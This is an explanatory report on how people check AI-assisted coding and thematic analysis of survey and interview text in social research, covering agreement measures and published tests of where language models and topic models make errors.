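# Human oversight of analysis shared between AI and people in social research

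## How a hybrid analysis pipeline works and where people check it

Open-ended survey answers, interviews and similar texts give social researchers detail that tick-box questions lose, but researchers must sort them into categories before counting or comparing them. People used to do nearly all of that sorting by hand. Researchers now give much of it to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can read, label and write text on instruction. A hybrid pipeline is a sequence of analysis steps, some done by an AI system and some by people. Survey researchers already use AI widely for steps from transcription to exploratory modelling, as Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues describe in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (2026). People usually check only part of the output, and an error at one step can be invisible at the next.

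### One answer on its way through

A hypothetical survey about looking for a home collects 10,000 open-ended answers. One respondent says in a Spanish voice message that the letting agent heard her accent and told her the flat had gone, but that a colleague of hers got a viewing that same afternoon. Her answer reports discrimination, though she never uses the word.

The first stage is data collection, in which researchers write the question and try it out on a few people. An AI system can also ask the questions and fit follow-ups to each reply. In Anthropic Interviewer, a tool made by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, researchers set the goals of the study, Claude drafts an interview guide, the researchers revise and finalise it, and Claude then conducts the interviews.

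The AI system next transcribes the recording and translates the transcript into English. If it transcribes *acento* (accent) as *asiento* (seat), it removes the one word that tied the refusal to the woman's origin. The English version may still read smoothly, so someone reading it alone will not notice the error. A Spanish speaker who checks the transcript against the recording will catch it. People therefore check this step by comparing a sample of transcripts with the audio and a sample of translations with the originals.

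Cleaning removes blank answers, duplicates, spam and personal details. An AI system can decide what to remove, answer by answer, under a rule that people write. People can also read some of the discarded answers. This check matters because discarded answers are never coded, so a reviewer who starts from the coded data cannot find them.

The next step is coding, which means assigning categories, called codes, to pieces of text. The codebook defines each code and when it applies. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, work through a codebook that scores how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" gets 0. A student who names Friday's tutorial and promises to read all the materials gets 1, and one who names the five assigned articles gets 2. For the housing survey, the codebook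 must specify whether an answer counts as discrimination when the respondent describes unequal treatment without calling it discrimination. Suppose it does. The model receives that rule and the woman's answer, and returns yes or no.

In deductive coding, the researchers fix the codebook in advance and the model applies it. Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2025) describes how researchers at the US polling organisation had GPT-4.1 mini classify Reddit posts and comments, with prompts that mirrored the codebooks the team had used to create its own validation data. In inductive coding, the categories come from the data. An LLM may read a few thousand answers and propose twenty categories, which people then merge, rename or throw out. Many projects combine the two, drawing categories from the data first and then applying them to every text as a fixed codebook.

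To find out how well the model codes, people label test cases under a stated procedure. These reference labels are often called a gold standard. In a careful version, two people code each text blind, without seeing what the model or the other person assigned. They adjudicate disagreements by a stated rule, for instance by giving a third coder the final word. Fang and colleagues insist that the test cases stay out of the examples in the prompt, since a model that has already seen the answers will look better than it is. They also warn that reference labels contain mistakes, so some of the model's apparent errors will be the coders' errors. Agreement among the coders also sets a realistic limit on how much agreement to expect from the model. In the study-goal example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached an agreement above 0.85 in a pilot, so it was reasonable to hope for a similar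 result from an LLM. Where people agree only moderately on what a code means, it would be unrealistic to expect near-perfect agreement from a model.

The team labels test cases to measure how often the model errs. When people review outputs, they read what the model assigned and correct mistakes, but this fixes only the outputs they read.

After coding, the system groups codes into themes. If the model missed the discrimination in the woman's answer, the answer may end up under "viewings cancelled at short notice", next to complaints about disorganised agents. A person can check a theme by reading the answers under it to see whether they belong together. In the statistical analysis, her answer is a 1 or a 0 in a column, and the analyst compares the share of 1s between, say, tenants born abroad and tenants born in the country. An LLM can write the code for that comparison, and a person can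 read and rerun it. But correct code does not fix a wrong label, and Fang and colleagues point out that labelling errors can bias regression coefficients and distort p-values even when accuracy looks high.

Finally, the system drafts a report and picks quotations. A person compares the figures and quotations with the data, then approves the text or sends it back. Coding errors are hardest to catch at this stage because the person approving the report sees a percentage without the woman's story beside it.

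### Measuring the model against people

In the invented survey, 500 of the 10,000 answers report discrimination. The model flags 400 answers, and 300 of those do report discrimination.

| | Reports discrimination | Does not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags it | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Model does not flag it | 200 | 9,400 | 9,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 200 are missed cases, texts that belong to the category but did not get the code. The 100 are false flags, texts that got the code but do not belong. The example assumes that the number of true cases, 500, is known so that the arithmetic is easy to follow. A real project would have to estimate that number from reference labels on a sample.

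Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is (300 + 9,400) / 10,000, or 97%. Precision, the share of the model's flags that are right, is 300 / 400, or 75%. Recall, the share of true cases that the model flags, is 300 / 500, or 60%.

So the model misses 40% of the people who reported discrimination but is still 97% accurate, because discrimination is rare in these data. Of the 9,700 correct decisions, 9,400 were on answers about rents, distances and damp that didn't mention discrimination. A program that flagged nothing would be right 9,500 times, so it would have zero recall but 95% accuracy, only two points below the model. The totals are also misleading, though less so. The false flags offset half of the misses, so the survey would report discrimination in 4% of answers when the true figure is 5%.

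Two common measures correct for agreement that would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa compares two coders, here the model and the reference labels:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each kept its own overall rate of saying yes but scattered the yeses at random. The reference labels say yes to 5% of answers and the model to 4%, so

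$$p_e = 0.05 \times 0.04 + 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.914$$

and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.97 - 0.914}{1 - 0.914} \approx 0.65$$

Chance alone would give 91.4% agreement. The model achieves about 65% of the possible improvement over that, which is a kappa of about 0.65. The program that flags nothing has a kappa of zero.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement actually observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if one pooled all the labels and paired them at random. For a yes/no code with two coders, $D_o$ is just the share of texts on which they differ, here 0.03. The pool holds 20,000 labels, 900 of them yes and 19,100 no, which gives

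$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 900 \times 19{,}100}{20{,}000 \times 19{,}999} \approx 0.086$$

and an alpha of about 0.65, practically the same as kappa. Alpha earns its extra trouble in messier projects. It takes any number of coders, copes with texts that some coders skipped, and can weigh disagreements by size, so that on the study-goal scale a 0 against a 2 counts for more than a 0 against a 1.

Researchers conventionally rely on codes with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80, and do not use codes below that. The invented model falls just below 0.67, even though its accuracy would look very good in a report. However, these thresholds were developed for agreement between human coders. Fang and colleagues want researchers to set the target before they begin and to base it on what the labels are for, not on an arbitrary benchmark, which seems right. A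 recall of 60% is enough for a team that wants thirty vivid quotations about discrimination, since 300 true cases are plenty to choose from, but it is too low if the team wants to know how common discrimination is.

Kappa and alpha also treat the two coders alike, so they don't distinguish the model's missed cases from its false flags. A project leader needs to know the difference. If the error counts were reversed, so that the model made 200 false flags and missed 100 cases, both measures would stay at 0.65. Recall and precision would change, so a report should give them for each code that matters.

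The make-up of the test set also changes the figures. Fang and colleagues recommend a balanced one, so that a few common categories do not dominate the evaluation. Suppose the invented model is tested on 500 true cases and 500 other answers, and its error rate within each group stays the same. It still finds 300 true cases and misses 200, but it makes only about five false flags because there are far fewer other answers. Recall stays at 60%, precision rises to 98% and accuracy drops to just under 80%. A team that quoted the 98% for the whole survey would badly overstate the model's precision, because one flag in four is false among the 10,000 answers.

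### More than 80,000 interviews

One person could read the 10,000 survey answers in a little over 80 hours, assuming half a minute each. The interviews behind Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* would take far longer. In one week of December 2025, Claude interviewed 80,508 users in 159 countries and 70 languages. In an earlier test of the same tool with 1,250 professionals, interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes (Anthropic, 2025). If reading a transcript takes five minutes, reading all of them once would take about 6,700 hours, or some four years of one person's full-time work. A second blind coder would double that, and a change to the codebook may mean starting again. The readers would also need to know 70 languages between them or trust machine translation. In *Compacting*, a post on the study, the commentator benn recalls a World Bank project of the late 1990s with 60,000 participants,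 which took almost 400 people two years. A columnist in The Irish Times calls AI analysis at Anthropic's scale "probably a practical necessity", but worries that researchers may then never read what people told them.

Anthropic built classifiers on Claude that gave each interview one main category for what the person wanted from AI and as many codes as applied for what the person feared. Claude also picked out representative quotations. According to the passages of the study that benn quotes, the categories came from clusters that an algorithm had found in the answers, so the project went from inductive to deductive coding. By benn's account, 112,846 people took part, and before the coding Anthropic discarded about 32,000 interviews, more than a quarter, as spam, unserious or too thin.

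Anthropic reports that a small team of its researchers analysed the responses after identifying details had been removed, and that people manually reviewed the quotations chosen for publication. The review of quotations protects the speakers' privacy but does not test whether 18.8% is the right figure for those who most wanted "professional excellence". Anthropic describes the checks on coding accuracy more briefly. In its general description of the tool, it writes that researchers "validate and interpret the findings", and benn quotes the study as calling its classifiers "hand-validated", so people did compare some of Claude's codes with their own judgement. The term does not specify how many interviews they read, in which languages, whether they coded blind, or what recall they found for the rarer fears.

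Anthropic did report agreement rates for a separate study in June 2025. Human raters and Claude agreed in 93.9% of cases on a screener for content creation, 89.8% on whether a conversation contained pushback, and 84.3% on the type of emotional conversation. These are raw agreement percentages, like the 97% in the invented survey. Readers can't work out from them how many true cases Claude missed without knowing how common each category was.

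The classifiers' output has since been used as data for further statistics. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used Claude to infer from the same interviews what job people had and whether they felt that AI threatened it. It then compared that worry with the share of each job's tasks for which people use Claude. For every ten-percentage-point increase in that share, the proportion of people who felt threatened rose by 1.3 percentage points. Anthropic cautions that the inferred occupations and other attributes could be wrong. The direction of the errors matters more here than their number, because Claude inferred both the job and the worry from the same interview. If Claude recognises fear of replacement more readily in a programmer's phrasing than in a teacher's, part of the measured relationship comes from how Claude classified the interviews.

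## Errors in coding individual answers

In the housing survey, the model misses 200 answers that report discrimination and wrongly flags 100 that do not. To reduce these errors, the team has to know what caused them. A fuller definition of discrimination helps if the codebook was unclear about whether unequal treatment counts, but it will not fix answers that the model skipped.

Many of the clearest examples come from Langer Research's *A Pilot Test of AI Coding of Open-Ended Survey Responses*. In the summer of 2025, the US polling firm gave Claude Opus 4 the 1,166 responses to a 2024 Texas poll question about what was going well with the public schools in respondents' communities. The firm's analysts had already coded the responses by hand. Normally, two of them code every answer independently and then reconcile their differences.

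Claude first had to invent its own categories. The analysts checked the first 500 responses and found 97 with plainly wrong codes and 76 with real content but no code, for a total of 173 failures (35%). In another 115 responses, people had skipped the question, had no opinion or wrote nothing of substance. Among the remaining 385, the failure rate was 45%. The analysts then gave Claude the names of their own 45 categories and asked it to code the responses again. This time, 823 of the 1,166 responses (71%) had at least one mismatch with the human coding.

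### Matched words, lost tone and blank rows

Some of the codes Claude assigned shared a word with the answer but little of its meaning. It put "Parents seem to care" under "teacher care and dedication". When a respondent wrote that children "in my community" were taught well, Claude chose "community involvement". It put praise for a good district in a small community under small class sizes, among other codes. If a tenant in the housing survey joked that the damp doesn't discriminate because every flat has it, a model that matches words would flag the answer for discrimination.

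Other codes reversed the respondent's meaning. Asked what was going well, one person complained that school board members were in it for themselves. Claude coded the answer as "leadership/administration", which counted the complaint as praise. The wording of the question made such errors more likely, because some people answered by describing what was going badly. But in the second test, Claude had separate categories for positive and negative attitudes and still coded "I think Texas public schools are declining" as positive. Each error of this kind removes an answer from the critics' count and adds it to the supporters', so the difference between the two counts shifts by two.

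Models sometimes code by matching words even when the codebook contains an exclusion meant to prevent it. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o code 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software, discussed how projects had done after a probationary period. The definition of "mentor engagement" excluded emails that merely mention a mentor's perspective. One researcher read 60 emails that the model had given this code and judged just over half to be wrongly coded, nearly all because the model had violated the definition. GPT-4o also treated talk about a rule as evidence of following it. In 17% of the emails it coded as "policy compliance", people were debating what the policy required.

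Across the six codes in that study, between 8% and 54% of the model's positive decisions were wrong. Yet in an earlier test the model had scored between 0.74 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The researchers had deliberately included a high share of true cases in the test set, which inflates precision, as the balanced test set did in the housing example.

Claude also left some clear answers in the Texas survey uncoded. The 76 uncoded answers in the first test included "There is no violence" and "Good quality teaching". In the second test, Claude left 153 responses uncoded, mostly from people who had no opinion or did not answer, although the list included categories for these cases.

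The set-up may have contributed to the errors. From a single instruction, Claude had to return a spreadsheet with 1,166 rows and 45 category columns, more than 52,000 cells. Some of its stranger choices look more like marks placed in the wrong column than misreadings, though Langer Research did not test this explanation. For example, Claude coded "sports" as "food and nourishment", and "access to meals" as both "sports and extracurricular activities" and "graduation rates". Blanks are at least easy to find, because a script can count them without anyone reading the answers.

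### Needs that the codebook lacks or people only imply

A much larger test had far better results, and its errors were harder to spot. KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform for humanitarian organisations, tested 46 configurations of 20 AI models in April 2026 and published the results that June in a preprint, *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026). The models read 150 synthetic interview transcripts in which refugees describe what they still need in a camp. They had to give each transcript one code for the speaker's main need. The codes were seven named needs, such as food, physical safety and inclusivity, plus "other" and "unrelated response".

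Two experienced coders labelled the transcripts independently and disagreed on 5.3% of them, with an alpha of 0.938. A lead researcher settled the disagreements. Every model received the full codebook, including the rules for borderline cases, and coded each transcript seven times. The code a model gave most often for a transcript counted as its final answer.

Of the 46 configurations, 32 reached an alpha of 0.80 or more against these reference labels. Gemini 3.1 Pro at medium reasoning scored highest, at 0.922, and Mistral Large 3 scored lowest, at 0.169. The researchers then looked closely at the best configuration of each of the 14 models that had reached 0.80. When these models were wrong, they had usually picked a need that the speaker described as important but that wasn't the main one. This happened in 7% to 15% of codings. Codes with no basis in the transcript were much rarer, at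 0.1% to 3.6%. Some of these came from matching words, as when several models coded transcripts that mentioned children as being about education even though nobody was talking about school.

None of the 14 models was strong at recognising needs outside the codebook. A need for heating or clothes should be coded as "other", but the models tended to choose the nearest named category. This may be because "other" has no content of its own to match. A speaker who says that the cold makes her children ill has mentioned something close to medical treatment, and the model has to reject that code before choosing "other". The error also hides a weakness in the codebook. If 60 people ask for heating and the model spreads their answers across health, income and safety, the researchers won't see the many "other" answers that would prompt them to add a category.

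Physical safety was difficult for 13 of the 14 models according to the preprint's text, and for all 14 according to its table. People rarely state this need outright. Someone who feels threatened in a camp may find it risky to tell an interviewer, so she might say only that her daughters no longer fetch water after dark. A person or model reading hastily could code that answer as a water problem.

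Answers about discrimination caused similar trouble. The codebook told coders to choose "inclusivity" when discrimination kept someone from another service, including medical treatment. Six of the 14 models were weak at this and tended to code the service that the speaker had been denied. Suppose a man explains that the camp clinic sends his family away because of their ethnicity. If a model codes his answer as "medical treatment", it looks like a report of a shortage, and an aid agency might respond with more medicine or another nurse, which would not get his family treated. Coding it as "inclusivity" would give the agency a reason to find out who gets treated and to deal with the staff who refuse people. With enough such errors, the results show a serious shortage of care and hardly any discrimination, so nobody looks into the clinic's conduct.

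A high overall score does little to rule out such errors. The open-weights model gpt-oss-120b reached an alpha of 0.876 and assigned baseless codes in only 0.6% of cases. Marston and colleagues recommend it for organisations that want to keep sensitive interviews on their own servers, but it was one of the six models that were weak on discrimination.

The ratings are rough because only 19 transcripts tested this skill. A model was rated strong if it got more than 91% of them right (at most one mistake) and weak if it got less than 80% right (at least four mistakes). The preprint is also inconsistent about GPT-5.4, whose recognition of discrimination is rated moderate in the text but strong in the table. With so few transcripts, one answer could separate those two ratings. The evidence that models struggle with this code is more convincing than the ranking of individual models.

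KoboToolbox has an interest in a good result because it builds AI coding into its platform, which the researchers disclose. They kept the people who made the reference labels out of the work on the prompts, and they report all 46 results, including the poor ones. However, nobody outside the project registered or reviewed the plan beforehand. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the transcripts and was also one of the models tested, and everything was in English. Real interviews, with interruptions, dialect and translation errors, could well be harder to code. The preprint does not present the models as replacements for people, and it proposes closer human review for themes such as safety and discrimination.

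### Labels that lean towards the acceptable

People often shade their survey answers towards what sounds respectable, a tendency called social-desirability bias. In the preprint *Two Wrongs, No Right* (June 2026), Kotte looked for a similar bias in the labels that models assign. The audit covered three small open models from 2023 and 2024 (Zephyr, Mistral and Qwen2.5), each with about seven billion parameters. The models labelled tweets for six tasks, including hate speech, offensive language and views on abortion. The table gives the results for two of these tasks with a plain prompt.

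| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Other tweets flagged as hateful | Estimated share of hateful tweets (reference: 43.0%) | Estimated share opposed to abortion (reference: 67.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% | 27.9% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% | 43.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% | 43.9% |

Mistral and Qwen2.5 found nearly all the hate speech but also flagged more than half of the harmless tweets. Zephyr erred in the opposite direction on offensive language, missing 72.9% of the offensive tweets and flagging only 3.1% of the rest. Two teams using different models on the same tweets could therefore report opposite trends in online abuse.

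Zephyr's estimate for hate speech matches the reference exactly, but only because its errors happen to cancel out. In the sample of 500 tweets, its error rates work out to about 68 missed cases and 68 false flags. A team that checked only the total would not have noticed these errors.

All three models labelled too many tweets about abortion "none", meaning no clear position. Rewording the prompt did not solve this. Mistral's estimate of the opposed share fell to 37.1% when the prompt stressed safety and fairness. It rose to 53.9% when the prompt let the model reason briefly before answering, but that was still more than 13 points too low.

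It is less clear that social desirability explains these errors. A small model that failed to recognise implied opposition would also choose "none", even if it had no preference for moderate labels. The three models also differ in their training data and methods, so comparing them can't isolate a cause, and Kotte does not claim that it does. Kotte also warns against applying the audit's error rates to larger models. The audit's more useful lesson is that a project coding contested opinions should measure missed cases and false flags separately for each opinion, because the model may recognise one side well and the other poorly.

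Larger models have trouble with opinions and intentions too. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (Matveyenko, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Muse, an AI assistant for qualitative research built at the RAND Corporation. With GPT-4o, the average kappa for codes about sentiment or intent was only 0.23. The low score was partly due to a missing instruction. Human coders had to label every tweet about Catalan independence as for, against or neutral, but the model judged each label separately and was not told that one of them always had to apply.

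### When the human code is the wrong one

In all these figures, any difference from the human code counts as an error by the model. To find out how often that is fair, the Muse team examined a sample of mismatches. They used an ensemble of GPT-4.1, o3 and gpt-oss-120b to code two sets of texts that people had already coded: Reddit posts about dieting and eating disorders, and interviews about sustainability. Two researchers then reviewed 50 false flags and 50 missed cases from the Reddit posts, and 50 false flags and all three missed cases from the interviews. Three missed cases are too few to give meaningful percentages.

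| What contributed to the mismatch | Reddit, false flags | Reddit, missed cases | Interviews, false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human coder departed from the codebook | 66% | 74% | 96% |
| Code had too loose a definition | 80% | 71% | 18% |
| Cut-off for assigning the code was badly set | 24% | 16% | 2% |
| Model error without any apparent reason | 35% | 17% | 2% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one mismatch can have several causes. The cut-off matters because Muse scores how well a code fits each text from 1 to 10, and the user sets the minimum score for applying the code. The researchers also looked for excerpts that were too short to judge without the surrounding text.

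Two codes often fit the same text because their definitions were loose. The Reddit codebook defined "thinspiration" as a drive to be thinner and "weight loss" as losing body weight. A post by someone who wants to lose ten pounds arguably fits both. Fatigue may have added to the problem. Of the 50 false flags, 31 were in texts to which people had already given at least three other codes, so a coder could easily have overlooked one more.

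The researchers who blamed the original coders for most mismatches belonged to the team that had built the tool, and they could see the models' reasoning when they judged. They barely agreed with each other in their first round, with a kappa of 0.11, and reached 0.91 only after several meetings. The analysis gives good reason to think that human codes contain many errors, but it isn't reliable enough to put the proportion at two thirds or three quarters.

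Research on a wider set of topics supports the general point. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took yes/no coding tasks from 14 political science studies. They coded 100 texts from each by hand and gave the same codebooks to 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Except for one older model, the models agreed with each researcher about as well as the three researchers agreed among themselves. The models disagreed with one another mostly on the texts the researchers disagreed on, and a clearer codebook raised agreement among both people and models. But the researchers deliberately did not train together or discuss hard cases. A well-trained team would probably agree more, which would make the models look worse by comparison.

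A long codebook can make the models look worse than they are. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, had five models and three trained people apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. They measured the overlap between two sets of codes as the number of codes in both divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model. An education expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. When the expert preferred one, it was the human set in 51.5% of cases and the model's in 48.5%, a difference that could easily be chance. One expert's judgment is weak evidence of quality, but the result does show that low agreement doesn't necessarily mean bad coding.

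Reasonable coders may differ over whether a remark about parents in the Texas survey belongs under community involvement, but coding "sports" as food was clearly an error.

### Why the Texas pilot and the KoboToolbox benchmark differ

In the Texas pilot, Claude Opus 4 fully matched the human coding on 29% of responses when it had the 45 category names. In the KoboToolbox benchmark, the best model matched the human coding on 92.6% of codings. The two tests differed in nearly everything, so it is impossible to calculate exactly how much each difference contributed to the gap, but other results roughly indicate which ones mattered.

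The task and the scoring probably account for a large part. The benchmark asked for one code out of nine. The pilot allowed any combination of 45, and a single extra code was enough to make a response count as a mismatch. Claude did add codes freely, with an average of 1.5 per coded response against the analysts' 1.2. Suppose it had been right on each of the 45 yes/no decisions with the same probability, independently of the others. An accuracy of 97.3% per decision would then have been enough to produce the pilot's result:

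$$0.973^{45} \approx 0.29$$

That accuracy still means about 1.2 wrong decisions per response, as many as there were codes to assign. But it also shows how strict a standard full agreement is when the codebook is long. In the study of teachers' messages, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had complete definitions for all 72 codes, yet their code sets matched a human coder's exactly in only 14% and 17% of cases. Much newer models with a better prompt can therefore score below the pilot on this measure when the task is harder.

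In the Muse tests, the model also agreed with people better when it chose among fewer than about six related codes at once than when it judged each code separately. With ten or more codes at once, it did worse. A team with 45 categories could ask the model about a few at a time, but this would take more requests and cost more.

The model and its settings also matter. The benchmark provides the best evidence because it kept the prompt and transcripts the same. With reasoning set to medium rather than off, Claude Sonnet 4.5's alpha rose from 0.651 to 0.838, and the share of codings in which it matched the main need rose from 70.7% to 86.2%. Marston and colleagues describe a consistent gain of 10 to 15 points from reasoning on their own score, which gives partial credit for near misses, but their full results show much smaller gains for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 gained about two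 points. GPT-5.4 did best at its low setting and slightly worse at each higher one, although differences of that size may be due to chance.

The benchmark did not include Claude Opus 4, but GPT-4.1, released around the same time, matched the main need in 68.6% of codings. If Opus 4 had done about as well under the same conditions, its age would explain a good part of the gap between it and the best models, but not a drop to 29%.

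The effect of the prompt is the hardest to judge. In the pilot, Langer Research gave Claude category names without definitions, so Claude had to infer the boundary between "teachers/teacher quality" and "education/learning (general)". Langer Research used a web interface, and its second prompt told Claude to forget the codes it had just assigned, which suggests that both tests took place in one conversation, with the old codes still in its context. Langer Research acknowledges that definitions, examples or a request to explain each code might have helped. It tested one question with one tool and has not published a rerun with a fuller prompt.

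Better instructions have helped modestly elsewhere. When the Muse team gave the model some of its own errors as examples, kappa rose by an average of 0.09 after six rounds. Results from other survey firms suggest that the pilot's set-up was unusually unfavourable. Langer Research notes that, at a conference in May 2025, teams from ICF and the Harris Poll reported that AI coding of open-ended answers aligned with their own in 76% and 75% of cases, though they may have counted agreement more generously.

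*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) is the closest newer comparison for the pilot's first test, in which Claude made its own categories. Five people and GPT-5.4 each drew categories from 903 answers to a survey of European PhD students. The study measured agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which compares how two coders group the answers, whatever they call the groups. A score of 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Agreement between people and the model was 0.61, not far below the 0.68 among people. But agreement varied widely between questions, so a good result on one question is weak evidence about another.

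The housing survey has some of the benchmark's advantages, since the model makes one yes/no decision with a written definition. But the code is discrimination, which many respondents will describe without naming, and six of the 14 models in the benchmark were weak at recognising that kind of description.

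## Errors in themes, summaries and interpretation

A reviewer can catch a wrong code by comparing one answer with its code. Themes and summaries are harder to check because each one covers hundreds of answers. Suppose an LLM reads the 400 housing answers flagged for discrimination and reports that letting agents turned people away over an accent or a foreign name. Every answer under that theme may fit it, and the summary reads like a competent analyst's work. But if a dozen wheelchair users among the 400 said agents refused to show them a ground-floor flat, the report would omit their answers, and a reader would have no reason to look for them.

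A reviewer can notice some of these errors from the source passage alone. Others require reading the whole transcript, and only a person who knows the community will notice the rest.

### Merged and split themes

Several recent tests of machine-made themes used BERTopic, a topic model rather than a chatbot. A topic model sorts texts into groups without predefined categories. BERTopic turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then finds dense clusters of texts and lists the words that are unusually common in each cluster. A person has to read those words, and preferably some of the texts, to work out what the cluster is about.

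In a study published in the *International Journal of Qualitative Methods*, journalism and nursing researchers at the University of Missouri tried BERTopic on 32 interviews with nursing teachers, practitioners and students about generative AI. People had already identified 12 themes in the interviews by qualitative content analysis. According to the news site Sada Elbalad, BERTopic produced at least one sufficiently similar topic for 11 of the 12. However, it sometimes combined several different ideas into one broad topic, and sometimes split one theme into smaller topics that made the main point harder to see. The team found little evidence that BERTopic could consistently add worthwhile insights of its own.

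A model can score 11 out of 12 even if it has merged many themes. Suppose human analysts of the housing survey find three themes: agents refuse people because of their origin, because they have children, and because they receive benefits. A topic model returns a single topic about refused viewings. That topic resembles all three themes, so the model scores three out of three unless each topic may count only once, even though it doesn't separate the reasons for refusal, which a housing charity would need to distinguish.

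Splitting a theme into several topics can also change which theme ranks first in a report. Suppose 150 answers describe refusals over origin and 90 describe refusals over children. If the system divides the answers about origin into three topics of 50, on phone calls, accents and cancelled viewings, refusals over children become the largest topic, even though each answer is placed sensibly.

To deal with these problems, the Missouri team developed the Alignment and Usefulness Rating Audit (AURA), a six-stage procedure for judging whether machine-made topics fit what people said and are useful to the researcher. The procedure requires a human analysis for comparison. Chau Tong, one of the researchers, says in KBIA's *New Mizzou research seeks to streamline focus group data using artificial intelligence* (2026) that "you have to have the human truth" to know whether the approach did well. This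 kind of audit is therefore more suitable for testing a system on material that people have already analysed than for checking themes in 10,000 answers that nobody has read. The study was also small and covered one profession, and its results for BERTopic can't be assumed to hold for ChatGPT or Gemini.

Merging seems to affect abstract themes most. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared BERTopic's topics with human coding of app store reviews and found a kappa of only 0.241. BERTopic did well on subjects with their own vocabulary. But for both trust and privacy, it agreed with the human coders in 0% of cases, because it put those reviews into larger topics such as general positive experience or comparisons of AI quality. People can write about trust without using any particular word for it, much as the woman in the housing survey described discrimination without naming it.

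To notice a merged theme, a reviewer needs to read many of the source passages under it, since the label and the top few quotations will usually look fine. Ornelas, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Thematic Analysis*, describe the check as asking whether the texts share a meaning or are only similar on the surface. To notice a split theme, the reviewer needs to compare passages from neighbouring themes side by side, because reading one theme at a time won't reveal that two of them are the same.

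### Views that drop out

A rare view can disappear before anyone writes a summary. BERTopic requires a minimum number of texts per cluster and puts texts that fit no cluster into an outlier group. *Characterizing Visual Accessibility Issues in AI Developer Tools* (2026) applied it to 600 reports of accessibility problems and got three clusters, with 262, 215 and 90 reports, and an outlier group with the other 33. The researchers set the threshold so that small, isolated groups would not be mistaken for meaningful themes, which is sensible if the aim is to find recurring themes. To interpret the clusters, they then read 50 random reports from each, so this sample of 150 contained no outliers.

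In that study, 5.5% of the texts were not placed in any cluster. The same share of the housing survey would be 550 answers, more than all the answers that report discrimination. Many of the 550 would probably be vague or off the subject, but they would also be likely to include experiences that only a few people share, such as being refused a flat because of a guide dog.

Topic models can also miss larger themes. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) ran two models, BERTopic and the older latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), on the same Reddit posts about generative AI in education. LDA treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. Four of the 18 LDA topics had no counterpart among BERTopic's 11, including one about the fear that AI will replace people's jobs. BERTopic had scattered the posts about this fear across other topics, where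 they looked like background noise.

The comparison is fairly rough because it relied on keyword overlap, and LDA also produced one topic that the researchers discarded as an artefact. Still, anyone who had read only BERTopic's output would have concluded that these communities hardly worried about jobs. The gap showed up only in a second analysis of the same posts.

LLMs have no cluster threshold, but a prompt that asks for the ten main themes tends to leave out less common ones in a similar way. A reviewer cannot detect the omission from any single passage. The reviewer needs answers that fall outside the themes, including unassigned and discarded texts, or a list of themes that somebody drew up independently. For interviews, the reviewer needs whole transcripts, because a remark made once in forty minutes may never have reached the excerpts from which the model built its themes.

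### Codes that no person wrote

Newer models find most of the codes that human coders find, and add many others. In *Agent-as-Peer-Debriefer*, Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-Plus draw codes from published interviews that people had already coded. One set was 39 interviews about Scrum, a way of organising software teams' work. On one research question for that set, GPT-5 working alone recovered 70.6% of the human codes, but only 23.6% of its own codes matched a human one.

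The two figures are compatible because the model can write any number of codes. If people wrote 20 codes and the model wrote 60, and 14 of the model's codes each matched a different human code, the model would have recovered 70% of the human codes, while 77% of its own would match no human code.

Lin and colleagues then added a step modelled on peer debriefing, in which a colleague with no stake in the study questions the coding. They used additional LLM agents as the colleagues. Each agent could keep, rename, move, merge or split the codes from one point of view, such as staying close to the speakers' wording or looking for practical uses. Staying close to the wording raised the share of human codes recovered to 88.2%. Other points of view raised the share of GPT-5's codes that matched a human one to as much as 46.9%, compared with 32.3% when the model revised its codes without one. But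 the revised sets of codes were less varied, so the revision may have removed some unusual codes.

These figures depend on how the researchers defined a match. They compared the embeddings of the two codes and rescaled the similarity to run from 0 to 1. The cut-off was 0.7, which is only 0.4 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. They inspected pairs near the cut-off by hand, but a broad code could still match a human code that makes a finer distinction.

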